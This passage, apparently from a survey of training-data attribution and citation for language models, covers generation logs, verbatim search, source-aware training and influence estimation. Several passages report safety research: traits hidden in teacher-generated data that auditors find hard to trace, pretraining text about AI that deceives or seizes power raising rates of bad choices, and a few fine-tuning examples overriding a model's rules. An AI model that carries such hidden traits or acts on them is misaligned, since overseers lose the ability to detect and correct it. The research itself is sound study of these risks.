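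A training-data record could cite Stack Exchange correctly here, down to each answer's author, without revealing the preference for owls. That preference came from the rule that chose the examples. In the number experiments, it came from a sentence in the teacher's instructions, which is not in any training document. The numbers did influence the student in the strict sense that it would not have changed without them, but even a perfect measure of influence would only identify a file of digits. A complete list of the training documents can therefore fail to explain a trait that those documents caused.

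### What a generation log could record

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by logging the source document, generating model and prompt for each synthetic text. They know all three when they create the text, so the log is far easier to produce than the history of a web page. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* treats the three as separate choices and tests them one at a time. K2-V2's developers already keep part of such a log. Each record contains the original page and its metadata, and their report names the generating model.

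A fuller entry would add the exact version of the model, the whole prompt including any system prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for discarding output. Such an entry would have immediately exposed the instruction to love cats. Even the model's name alone would help. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the same bias shows up in different words depending on which model wrote the data, so it is harder for auditors to find if they don't know which model that was.

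A prompt log can't reveal a trait the teacher model already has. Feng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers gave the teacher a preference by altering its internal activity instead of its instructions. The log for that data would contain an ordinary request for numbers. A reader tracing the preference to its source would need a record of how the teacher was made, and then a similar record for any model that had taught it.

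The log also doesn't separate what the source document contributed from what the generator added. For K2-V2, an AI judge checked the questions and answers generated from 8,000 pages and found that, on average, more than 95% were fully supported by the page. The rest included answers the generator had made up. A log would still list the page as their source, so the page's author could get credit or blame for a claim the page doesn't contain.

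A generation log also would not show whether a student model will pick up a hidden trait. The student models that named the cat 87% and 3% of the time learned from the same 25,800 number sequences, so their logs would be identical.

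## Linking a model's output to training documents

A training-data record covers a whole model, but checking or crediting a single answer requires knowing which training documents it relates to. A search program can look for those documents after the model answers, which works for any model whose corpus is available. Or the developer can train the model to name documents as it answers, which requires adding identifiers to the training text beforehand.

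### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, Ai2's search tool for its OLMo models, highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training corpus and shows documents that contain them. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer, called a span, that also occurs in the corpus. A span must consist of whole words and can't run past the end of a sentence or line. If one span lies inside a longer one, only the longer one counts.
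2. Keep the most distinctive spans. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the corpus, so long spans with rare words get the lowest values. It keeps the lowest, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to 10 documents for each span. If more documents contain it, pick 10 at random.
4. Join overlapping spans into one highlight, and combine excerpts from the same document.
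5. Rank the documents with BM25, a keyword method that rewards words shared with the question and answer, especially rare ones. Colours show whether a document's relevance is high, medium or low.

The first step takes the most work because an answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and the OLMo 2 corpus has 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which builds a suffix array in advance. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. A program can therefore find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion positions.

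For each token in a model's answer, OLMoTrace searches a sorted index of the training corpus for the text from that token to the end of the answer. The full text is rarely in the corpus, but the search still finds where it would fall in the sorted order. One of the two entries next to that position shares the longest possible opening with the text, so a single search finds the longest match starting at that token. Searches for different tokens can run at the same time. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, OLMoTrace's first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer.

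Liu and colleagues also checked whether the documents were on topic. A human expert scored them from 0 to 3, giving the top-ranked document an average of 1.90 and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o's scores were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28. The team then used GPT-4o's scores to tune the settings, which raised them to 1.82 and 1.50. These final scores may be a little generous because GPT-4o's scoring also guided the tuning. They also measure only whether a document is on topic, and an on-topic document may not support the answer's claims.

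Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause, as supporting evidence or as a citation, and one of their examples shows why. An OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace matched them to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo shouts this line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction is probably repeating it. The model could have learned it from any page that quotes the film.

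A match is very good evidence that the text is in the corpus. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt OLMoTrace's matching procedure because only part of its code was public. Their version, SimpleTrace, is about 19 times faster on the 6-trillion-token corpus of Olmo 3, although indexing that corpus took at least 60,000 processor hours. In a test with 360 passages from known documents, SimpleTrace found the exact text every time and the right document 357 times. The other three passages each occurred in more than 10 documents, and the right one was not among the documents sampled. SimpleTrace also joins overlapping spans only if the joined text occurs in the corpus. OLMoTrace doesn't check this, so its highlights can cover text that no training document contains.

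In ordinary use, models often produce little text that can be matched to training documents. Barmina and colleagues had three open models continue everyday sentences or sentences similar to their training data. The longest matching span averaged 13 to 18 tokens. At most 3 in 10,000 continuations were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document. The models often reproduced much more without a prompt, but most of this was duplicated licences, code and templates, which have no obvious single source to credit.

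### When the wording changes

A verbatim match fails as soon as the model changes a word. This is a particular problem for code, because anyone who adapts a program is likely to rename its variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested the effect using The Stack v2, a large collection of public code. They replaced some of the repeated words in fragments of known snippets with random strings, then checked whether a search method could find the original among 100,000 snippets.

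They compared OLMoTrace with a hybrid method of their own. The hybrid uses a small neural network to turn each fragment into a list of numbers, retrieves the 100 snippets with the most similar numbers, and ranks them with Winnowing, a plagiarism-detection method that compares hashes of short runs of characters. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks. A method scores 100 if it always puts the original first and 50 if it always puts it second.

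| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better only on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word. If a longer function uses a variable six times, renaming it can split the matching text into seven pieces, each of which may appear in many other programs. Winnowing adds up the matches between the renamed words, so renaming affects it much less.

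The comparison is slightly uneven because all of OLMoTrace's fragments went through the renaming program, while the hybrid method's scores seem to come from a test in which only half did. This is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap, since the hybrid method's average score fell by only 4 points when the chance of replacing a word rose from 10% to 60%. The fragments also came from the dataset rather than from a model, and a model may change more than names. Gurioli and colleagues left out heavier rewriting because such code may draw on many programs and so have no single correct source.

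Code has a great advantage for citation because a file can be traced to its authors through a public archive. The files in The Stack v2 come from one such archive, Software Heritage, and carry its persistent identifiers. These are computed from the content, so they can also be used to check that a file hasn't changed. Once a search finds the right file, the identifier leads to its repository, its history and therefore its authors. The dataset also records the licences detected in each file. Gurioli and colleagues' method finds a likely source, and the authors' names then come from the archive's records. The researchers stress that the method doesn't infer who wrote a piece of code from its style.

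### Finding a document that supports the answer

The answer to a factual question may be only a name or a date, which leaves almost no text to match against training documents. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test for this. They had three models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and other things that don't exist. They then trained nine open models on the articles and asked them short questions that were not in the training text. Search methods ranked the documents by how likely they were to support each answer.

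The team also made variants of every article. Some were paraphrases, and others placed the same facts in a new context. A third kind, the anti-document, kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answers. In the melting-point example, an anti-document might describe the compound's colour and discovery but not its melting point, and a method that only recognises topics would rank it highly.

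Li and colleagues measured how often a valid source appeared in the top 10 results. Standard search methods reached 37.3% on average, even with the best of 11 chosen separately for each model and type of question. A ranker trained to tell real sources from anti-documents and other similar texts reached 52.2%. It found a valid source for 77.2% of plainly worded questions but only 17.7% of those that referred to their subject indirectly. Some of these failures may be due to the models, since a wrong answer gives a ranker little information for finding the source. But the test had only a few thousand articles and their variants, while a web corpus has billions of documents.

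The test counted any paraphrase of the right article as a success. This makes sense for checking a fact, because each paraphrase supports the answer equally well, but it means the test can't show which version the model learned from. Li and colleagues therefore treat a high rank as evidence that a document supports the answer, and caution against reading it as proof that the document caused the answer.

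### Training a model to name its sources

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training a model to cite the documents it learned from. They created 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four fictional people. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The team inserted these identifiers into the text and continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on it. They then taught the model to follow each answer with the identifier of a supporting document. They used only half of the documents for this step, so that they could test whether the model could also cite documents it hadn't practiced citing.

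The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model did poorly on the unpractised half. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to the individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, and the model ranked the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. But repetition increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Putting the identifier at the end and having the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier also worked, but made answers longer.

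*CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to more realistic text. Its corpus of about 390 million tokens combined Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl web pages, arXiv papers and a set of fictional documents called RepliQA. The study used document titles as identifiers and compared two ways of teaching them to the model.

Passive indexing adds the title to the end of each passage and relies on the model to link the two. Active indexing adds machine-written exercises. Some name a document and ask about something in it, which trains the model to go from a source to its facts. Others ask a question that draws on two to four documents and provide an answer with a title after each claim, which trains the model to go from facts to their sources. The exercises came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus.

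The team tested the models on four sets of questions. For long answers, precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, and recall is the share of claims with full support. Another model judged the support. Each short-answer question had one correct document, so precision is the share of citations that named it and recall is the share of questions for which it was cited at all. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters:

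| Task | Source documents | Passive indexing: precision / recall | Active indexing: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (long answers) | Wikipedia | 24.1% / 24.2% | 30.9% / 31.1% |
| ELI5 (long answers) | Common Crawl | 8.9% / 9.0% | 29.3% / 29.5% |
| SciQAG (short answers) | arXiv papers | 2.4% / 2.4% | 32.6% / 33.6% |
| RepliQA (short answers) | Fictional documents | 2.4% / 2.5% | 24.4% / 25.7% |

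The largest gain in precision was 30.2 percentage points, on SciQAG, where about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. In the four-task comparison, the highest precision was 40.9%, from a 14-billion-parameter model on ASQA. The figures for short answers slightly understate precision, because some citations marked wrong were to another document that also supported the answer. In a separate check on RepliQA, this happened in 7% of cases.

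The Wikipedia task was easier from the start. Without indexing, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a precision of 20.0% on ASQA, probably because it had already learned many Wikipedia titles and because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. Huang and colleagues therefore checked whether active indexing had only taught the model to guess plausible titles. They trained a model on RepliQA alone and sorted the questions by how closely the correct title resembled the question and answer. Precision was 55.9% when the resemblance was strong and still about 40% when many other titles matched more closely. This is good evidence that the model had learned associations between facts and titles, although guessing helped.

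A model's ability to answer a question seems largely separate from its ability to cite the source. On SciQAG, active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6%, while answer accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 66.6%. In one example from RepliQA, the model correctly gave the date of the last game in Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" instead of the correct source, a document called "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen".

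Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing brings together the data that influenced an answer and the document that supports it, which are usually separate. They reason that each fact appears with its document's title during training, so producing the title shows where the fact came from. The Copenhagen answer is a counterexample, as are the 6.2% of cases in the RepliQA check where the model cited the right document but got the answer wrong. The exercises also complicate the claim, because a model that learned a fact from an exercise learned it from machine-written text, while the title credits only the document the exercise was based on.

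The computation required is another obstacle. At the same ratio, active indexing of the OLMo 2 corpus would add more than 32 trillion tokens of exercises. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting source-aware training to reliable sources such as Wikipedia, which would take far less computation but leave most web pages without a citation.

Developers could also train a model to name whole datasets, which is closer to how data citation works. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets a tag and trained models to add the right tag to an answer when a developer asks for it. The two models they tested named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier with no access to the models' internals did slightly better, at about 98%, so high accuracy may only mean that the five datasets are easy to tell apart. When the team forced the models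 to answer with a single letter, methods without this access did much worse while DebugLM remained accurate, which suggests that it doesn't depend on writing style. DebugLM has no tags for the data its base models were trained on earlier, so it could not name the source of anything learned from that data.

### Titles and persistent identifiers

Huang and colleagues chose titles as identifiers because models memorize them better than codes. In a preliminary test, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the arXiv papers, using a different type of identifier each time. After each training run, they gave the model a paper and had it rank the possible identifiers.

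| Identifier | Ranked first when correct |
|---|---|
| Title | 53.3% |
| Keywords from a hierarchy of topics | 32.0% |
| Subject area followed by keywords | 28.7% |
| Keywords followed by subject area | 26.7% |
| Title, with no training on the papers | 9.7% |
| Number based on groups of similar papers | 2.0% |

Khalifa and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Replacing surnames with random eight-digit numbers lowered the share of correct identifiers from 47.3% to 39.8%. But the model answered more questions correctly with the numbers, so the gap was narrower for questions with both the right answer and the right identifier, at about 42% for surnames and 38% for numbers. Neither team reports testing DOIs, but a string like 10.4232/1.14153 looks more like the numbers than the titles. Huang and colleagues think compact codes might have an advantage in much larger corpora, where memory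 is scarcer.

Many web pages have no usable title, so the team had a language model write one. It also had a model rename documents with duplicate titles until every title in the corpus was unique. When the team found no page that supported the expected claims for some practice questions, it had GPT-4o write 7,593 documents in the style of web pages, and a citation to one of these would name a page that was never on the web.

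Like a persistent identifier, an invented title distinguishes a document from others in the same corpus. But another corpus could use the same title for a different document, and no lookup service translates the title into an address. The title also doesn't specify a version or creator. If the corpus builders rename the document, the model will keep producing the old title until someone retrains it.

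A developer could avoid most of these problems by teaching the model titles and keeping a table that maps each title to an identifier. The identifier could be a DOI for a paper, or Common Crawl's capture identifier and a digest for a web page. Huang and colleagues already restrict their models to titles that exist in the corpus, so every citation would have an entry in the table. Readers would reach the exact document the model named, but they would still have to check whether it was the right one, because the table can't correct a wrong title.

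### What each kind of link proves

Suppose a model gives the compound's melting point, and a user tries to trace the figure in each of these ways.

| Link | What it proves | What might happen in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim match | The text is in the corpus | The search finds the sentence in the news story, but the model learned the figure from the encyclopedia |
| Supporting document | The document backs up the claim | The encyclopedia article gives the figure, and so do its mirrors |
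| Title produced by the model | The model learned to associate the title with this kind of question or fact | The model names an article about the compound that doesn't mention its melting point |

To confirm that a document in a ranked list supports a fact in a model's output, someone has to read the document and find the fact in it. Titles that a model has learned to cite need the same check, as do citations to pages it retrieves while answering. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined a model's internals and found that whether the model attached a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in both texts.

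None of these links shows influence, because nobody has tested how the model would answer without the document. The experiments with fictional facts come closest. In the biographies that Khalifa and colleagues used, each fact belonged to only one document, so a correct answer almost certainly depended on that document rather than on a lucky guess. But that dependence comes from how the team built the corpus, and it would exist even if the model cited nothing. A real fact, such as a melting point, may appear on hundreds of pages, so removing the one that the model cites might not change its answer.

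## Measuring which datasets changed a model's behaviour

Influence, the difference that leaving data out of training would make to a model, has a simple formula. For a source *D* and some measure *f* of how a model behaves, such as a test score or the probability of a particular answer:

influence of *D* on *f* = *f*(model trained with *D*) − *f*(model trained without *D*)

The result depends on the measure, because a source can raise one score and lower another. It also depends on what replaces the missing data. If nothing does, the second model gets less training, and if other text fills the gap, the comparison includes the effect of that text. Two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different models, because the starting parameters and document order are usually random, so a careful experiment would average over several runs.

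A few teams have trained the models and made this comparison for whole datasets, which are what people cite. Nobody can do it for every page in a web corpus.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers trained language models on their members' works. The Ministry of Culture and Equality instructed the National Library to produce evidence for designing a payment scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting experiments.

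The library was well placed to do this because it has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers. The team built a base corpus of 40.1 billion words without the publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, and an extended corpus of 82.1 billion words with them. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps, which meant about three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one. To separate the effects of different kinds of text, the team trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on each of nine subsets of the copyrighted works. It tested the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including translation, summarising and answering questions.

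| Text added | Words added | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended corpus | 42.0 billion | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

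Newspapers produced the largest gain for their size. The gains from adding newspapers and nonfiction books separately totalled 9.59%, but adding them together produced a gain of only 6.52%, so a payment scheme would need a further rule for dividing the joint gain.

The figures for the subsets may be too high because those models had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, and none of the study's 17 models was a base model with the same extra training on its old data. The top row doesn't show the effect of copyrighted works alone, because they make up only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The team also added text in other languages to keep the balance between languages the same. The study had only one model for each condition, so there is no way to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

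The result for fiction depends as much on the tests as on the books. Adding fiction made the model's writing more varied, but the tasks barely tested creative writing or following a plot. A scheme that paid by the average score on these tasks would give novelists nothing. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests that cover both skills.

The team repeated the main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. This time the copyrighted works made very little difference. The reason may be that a model already trained on a lot of text gains less from any addition, or that Mistral's developers had already used similar material. Nobody outside the company can check the second explanation, because the company hasn't published what it used. The team considers its choice of an undocumented model a design flaw and says it should have used a documented one like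 OLMo. So even a direct measurement of influence can depend on a record of the starting model's training data.

### Switching off one contributor's data

Training those 17 models took 270,000 processor-hours, too much to repeat every time a data owner wants to know how their data affected a model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built so that the comparison takes almost no computation.

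FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a common design in which most layers contain several alternative modules, called experts, and a small router picks which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. Shi and colleagues do it separately:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public web text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert next to the public one and trains it on their own data. Everything else in the model stays fixed.
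3. The owner sends back the trained expert, with a list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text it suits. The data never leave the owner's computers.
4. The developer puts all the experts into one model.

The experts work together because each owner trained theirs alongside the same public expert. The final model has 37 billion parameters. Seven datasets stood in for closed data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Adding the experts trained on these datasets raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41%, although the second average is only 24% higher than the first.

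The developer withdraws one owner's data by deleting that owner's expert. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks stayed about the same.

In the simplest version of FlexOlmo, this measures influence exactly. No other part of the model had contact with the news data, so what remains is the model the developer would have had if the news owner had never joined. The best-scoring version isn't quite as exact, because it adds a last step in which each owner picks out public documents that resemble their own data, and the developer uses these to adjust the whole router. Deleting an expert afterwards doesn't remove what the router learned from that owner's chosen documents. Skipping this step lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss if money depends on the measurement.

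The method has other drawbacks. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, using twice the computation, averaged 51.5. Sharing an expert can also leak a little of the data. Shi and colleagues tried to make the models reproduce 10,000 of the mathematics documents, and succeeded with 0.7% of them for FlexOlmo and 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on them. Deleting an expert removes only that owner's copy of an article, so the article still influences the model if it is also in the public web text.

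### Text that changes a model's conduct

The experiments so far measured ability, but training text can also affect how a model tends to behave. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from research papers to science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on this writing makes a model more likely to behave that way.

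The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly from DCLM, the collection that also supplied most of OLMo 2's web pages. For the second, they removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that a filter had flagged as being about AI or malevolent non-human minds, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained the last two on the ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. The team then gave each model thousands of imagined situations and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action.

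| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the machine-written documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two options, and the team asked it with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would score 50%. The models that scored 45% and 51% were close to that, and the difference between them is weak evidence that stories about bad AI do harm. The drop to 9% is much more convincing, especially as it carried over to situations that the added documents didn't cover. The team could afford only one training run for each model, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting badly in practice.

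This kind of influence is hard to express as a citation. The documents the filter caught came from a huge number of websites and had only their subject in common. Citing DCLM would cover all of them, but also the nine-tenths of the collection that had nothing to do with AI.

Later training can also change a dataset's effect. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the one trained with documents about good behaviour did so only 9% of the time. The model trained with documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, although those documents had made it slightly worse before post-training.

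Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few later training examples can override a source's influence on a model's behaviour. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with over 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an invented shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same decision. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that put money first, the figure fell to 13%, although the two models' training-data records would be almost identical. In conversation, the second model showed as much knowledge of the charter as the first and still claimed to prefer following rules.

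A dataset's effect can also grow during post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), adding text about a desired character to pretraining made a difference of only 2.8 points on a test of risky behaviour at the end of pretraining, but 18.2 points after post-training. A data owner may therefore learn very little about the model people use from a measurement taken before post-training.

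### Estimating influence without retraining

For single documents, researchers have to estimate. Most of their methods descend from influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Instead of removing a document, they ask what would happen if training gave it slightly more weight. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the formula as follows, with *z* for the training document and *q* for the model's answer:

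influence(*z*, *q*) = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*q*) · ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists, for every parameter, how the loss on the document would change if that parameter rose slightly. ∇*L*(*q*) does the same for the answer. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so the total is large when the same parameter changes would lower the loss on both the document and the answer. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse reduces the contribution of parameter changes that would sharply raise the training loss. A negative result means that more weight on the document would lower the loss on the answer, making the answer more likely.

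In a model with a single parameter, if the gradient is 0.4 for the document and 0.5 for the answer, and the curvature is 2, the influence is −(0.5 × 0.4) / 2, or −0.1. If the curvature were 20, because many other documents depended on the same parameter, the influence would be −0.01.

The formula gives a slope at one point, but removing a document is a much bigger change than slightly adjusting its weight. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat the effects of removing a document, changing its weight and replacing one mixture with another as separate questions, and warn that an estimate for one is not an estimate for the others.

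The formula is also impossible to compute exactly for a large model. With 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries. Chang and colleagues found a way round this in 2024 with TrackStar, which estimated influence across an entire pretraining corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model. The corpus was C4, a filtered web collection with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar works in four steps:

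1. Compute the gradient for every passage and divide each entry by its typical size, which the training program has already recorded. This stops a few erratic parameters from dominating.
2. Compress the billions of entries into 65,536 random combinations of them.
3. Estimate the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, and correct for it. This step also plays down whatever all the test questions have in common, such as their wording.
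4. Scale all the gradients to the same length, so that long or odd passages don't always come first, then compare each passage with the answer.

The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage, with passages averaging 440 tokens. Chang and colleagues used about 5,400 facts to compare TrackStar with the keyword method BM25 and with Gecko, a neural network that compares the meanings of texts. The last column below gives the effect of training the model for one extra step on a passage the method chose.

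| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without steps 3 and 4 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

Plain text search was better at finding passages that support a statement, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model, but some of the passages TrackStar ranked highly look strange. For the correct statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, its top passage was about a political scientist in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have been guessing an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian first name. If so, the passage could well have influenced the answer, even though nobody would cite it as a source.

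### Newer methods and harder tests

Later work has made TrackStar's lead look less secure. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* describes a method that briefly trains two copies of the model, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then looks for the training passages that the two copies predict most differently. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus.

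The evaluation used small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or old books. It trained a model for one step on each method's top 10 Wikipedia passages and measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. The new method's passages changed it by 78%, BM25's by 57% and TrackStar's by 8.9%, hardly more than the 8.8% for random passages. Chang and colleagues had found that TrackStar beat BM25 on a similar test. The later test used much smaller models, counted changes in both directions, and left out TrackStar's correction for the wording of the questions. Any of these differences could have reversed the order, so neither result shows which of the two methods finds more influential text.

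The same work also tested removal on four passages generated by the model trained on books. The team deleted each method's top-ranked 20, 50 or 100 training samples and trained a new model from scratch. Deleting the new method's choices worsened the model's prediction of those passages the most. Four passages are very few, but retraining without the samples is the test that defines influence, and most evaluations leave it out.

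Another way to get a firm answer is to teach a model things it could not have learned anywhere else. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, then tested whether each method could find the documents that taught a fact. When one document taught each fact, a gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of them. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in another way, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the wording of the question but described some other function reduced TRAK's success rate almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, though the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

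Yu and colleagues traced the failures to averaging. A document may contain hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them state the fact, so the average score mostly reflects the others. The usual loss makes this worse because the gradient for a token includes the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its gradient, and the tokens that state the fact are often ones the model has learned this well. The team switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the 10 highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, a simple gradient method found 1% of the documents before these two changes and 100% after. On a separate set of facts, where the team checked the results by retraining, the change of loss improved them by up to 4.9 times.

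These numbers measure how well a method finds the whole group of documents that teach the same fact, which is slightly different from measuring the influence of one document. Removing one of 50 such documents will probably change nothing. Finding the whole group is more useful to someone who wants to know where a fact came from.

The same difficulty arises when researchers add up document scores to get a score for a dataset. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, subtract a penalty for overlap:

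predicted effect of a group = sum of the documents' scores − λ × ‖sum of the documents' updates‖²

An update is the change that a document would make to the model's parameters, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If two documents each push the parameters one unit in the same direction, their combined push has a length of 2 and a squared length of 4, compared with a squared length of 2 if they push at right angles. Near copies therefore count for less than documents that change the model in different ways. In practice, GRASP replaces the updates with compact summaries and tunes the weights of the penalty on separate test cases.

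To test this, the team trained a 50-million-parameter model many times on different subsets of a 10-billion-token collection and compared the predicted order of the subsets with the real one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, GRASP reached 0.361, against 0.174 for the next best method, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25. That is a large improvement, but GRASP still gets much of the order wrong, and the model is tiny by current standards.

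Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which the document was too coarse a unit for reducing toxicity, as it was in the tests with invented facts. Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents that did most to make a small model produce toxic text. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing small clusters of tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

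Matlin and colleagues also distinguish the past contribution of data from their future value. A document that helped a model early in training may add nothing once the model has learned its content. The Norwegian ministry asked about payment for works that developers use, but a developer deciding what to license next would need to know the future value of the data, which no score computed from an old model provides.

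### Comparing twelve methods

A data owner would want to know whether these methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth published the broadest comparison so far in November 2026. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks: following general instructions, mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the scores from 12 methods, in four families, on 1,000 random documents.

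| Family | Methods | What makes a document score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 4, including influence functions | It pulls the model's parameters the same way as the answer |
| Internal states | 3 | It produces similar activity inside the model |
| Embeddings | 2 | A separate neural network judges it similar |
| Shared words | 3, including BM25 | It has a similar pattern of word overlap with the training set |

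Methods from different families mostly disagreed, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Within families, only the two embedding methods clearly agreed on the full ranking. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the list showed the same pattern, so the disagreement wasn't just about the order of irrelevant documents. The level of disagreement was similar across models.

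Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test: whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was compared with one based on embeddings. If two rankings agree on a share *c* of all document pairs, their Kendall correlation is 2*c* − 1, so these thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3.

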